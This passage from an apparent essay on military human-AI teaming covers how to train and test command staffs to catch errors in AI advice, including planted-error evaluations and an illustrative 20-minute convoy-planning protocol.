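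Training with false alerts risks teaching people to distrust every alert. After a morning's training in which a third of the alerts were false, a dispatcher may reject good ones for weeks. Instructors would need to tell trainees the system's real error rate afterwards, include cases where rejecting the AI is the mistake, and score under-reliance as well as over-reliance. They should also include cases where the software misses something and gives no alert.

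Practice without AI is meant to preserve skills for when the system is down. In FireRescue1's *When the machine thinks for us*, Brian Schaeffer, the fire chief of Columbia, Missouri, recommends regular drills in map reading and tracking resources by hand, and tabletop exercises that compare the AI's plan with the officers' instincts. He also advises officers to justify an AI-assisted decision as if they had made it without a computer, and to ask afterwards what the model missed. These habits are sensible and inexpensive, but Schaeffer offers no test of them, and nobody knows how often a crew must practise to keep a skill.

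Training should also involve the whole team, because the person best placed to catch an error may not be at the screen. A paramedic needs to know that the dispatcher's "low risk" rating came from software, and the dispatcher has to learn to ask what the paramedic sees. Practice under disrupted conditions helped the simulated drone crews adapt to new situations later, but those situations were in the same simulator and the crews had no AI advice.

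No published study seems to have followed a team from practice with AI that fails into real operations. There is also little evidence that general lessons about AI help. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that doctors may benefit more from AI support if they also receive such lessons, but knowledge of AI made no detectable difference in the comparison of West Point cadets with the public.

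### Testing the whole team before use

Suppliers usually demonstrate a team working with good output, but a commander also needs to know how the team performs when the output is mediocre or poor. Evaluators could prepare four planning problems of similar difficulty and give each staff all four: one without AI, one with accurate AI output, one with two errors planted in the output and one with six. They would vary the order of these conditions between staffs and rotate the problems among them. They would also fix the output in advance so that every staff faced the same errors.

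Halfway through each problem, the situation should change in a way that is missing from the AI's data, such as the loss of a bridge. Evaluators would then record how long the staff took to notice, who reassigned the work and whether anyone questioned the old plan. They would also count the errors caught and the good advice rejected. With twelve six-person staffs and two hours per problem, this would take 576 officer-hours, which is a lot for an exercise but little compared with the losses from a failed operation.

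Current test methods largely leave out human supervision. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented practices for testing AI agents, systems that choose their own steps and tools, for use in military command. They identify human supervision as one of the areas where such agents undermine the assumptions behind ordinary testing, but they don't assess how to test it because that would require studies of people, which the reviewed practices don't cover.

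Their analysis does show why testing the software alone is not enough. Three agents might produce supply, strike and surveillance plans that are each sound but assume different timetables. Officers would once have found the conflict while coordinating with each other, but now another agent coordinates the plans. An agent that remembers past work also changes with use, so test results from March may not describe the system in June. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend narrow claims about specific uses, monitoring in service, and expiry dates for test evidence.

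CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which staff may use decision support. It also recommends training operators on the system's limits and requiring those involved in lethal operations to pass an examination. Units would need regular certification, and each would have a "responsible AI officer" to report incidents. The National Academies committee argued in 2022 that human-AI teams will not outperform people or AI alone unless people can predict the AI, trust it appropriately, decide accurately with its input and control it in time. It found no model that could quantify how much each feature of such a team matters.

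It is hard to tell from public sources how far armed forces follow this advice. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched its Agent Network, a system of AI agents that scans intelligence and presents options to commanders. At the launch it promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", but that promise did not mention tests of whole staffs. The Air Force recorded workload and teamwork in its DASH experiments but has published no results.

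Training and common standards also seem incomplete, though classified programmes may be further ahead. In a study, RAND urged the Air Force to build AI skills through a series of certificates (reported in Stassis, *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields*, August 2026). Tucker (*Will airmen trust AI?*, September 2026) wrote that getting leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents would require new doctrine, training and permissions. CNN found no single standard for verifying AI output across military organisations.

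### An illustration: one planning decision in 20 minutes

The following protocol, invented for illustration, combines several of these measures. Nobody has tested the combination. An army staff must decide whether a supply convoy should cross a bridge to the north or take a longer road to the south. The group consists of a commander, an operations officer, an intelligence officer, a logistics officer, a sergeant who reads the original reports, and a chief of staff who keeps time and can halt the order.

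| Minutes | What the staff does |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | The commander states the decision and the deadline. |
| 1–4 | With the AI's output hidden, everyone writes down a choice, the main reason, a confidence from 0 to 100, and one fact that would change their mind. Nobody enters this in the AI. |
| 4–6 | They read their notes aloud, the most junior first and the commander last. |
| 6–8 | The AI's recommendation appears, with a source beside each statement. The sergeant doesn't look at it and keeps reading the original reports. |
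| 8–12 | The officers list what the leading option assumes, choose the assumption that would do the most damage if it were wrong, and open the source behind it. |
| 12–14 | The sergeant says what she has found. |
| 14–16 | The AI argues against the leading option, and the officers answer with evidence. |
| 16–18 | The commander decides, and the chief of staff asks whether anyone sees a reason to halt. |
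| 18–20 | An officer sends the order and records whether it follows the AI's advice, why, and what news would reopen the question. |

Suppose five of the six prefer the bridge at first, and the AI recommends it too, citing a police report from 06:10 that the bridge is open. The officers open the report and see that the AI summarised it correctly. But the sergeant has found a message from the engineers, sent at 07:40, that limits the bridge to 20 tonnes. The AI had looked for open routes and left out the limit. The logistics officer knows that the fuel trucks weigh 30 tonnes, so the commander sends the lighter vehicles over the bridge and the fuel by the southern road. Checking the police report could not have revealed the problem, because the report was accurate and the limit was in a different message.

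If the staff had only five minutes, they could keep the written first judgement, the sergeant's report and the power to halt, and drop the rest. With only 20 seconds, they would have to rely on what they had practised.

The written notes and the round of reading aloud take five of the 20 minutes, time that might be better used for ordinary discussion. A fair trial would give other staffs the same AI output and 20 minutes to talk as they normally do.
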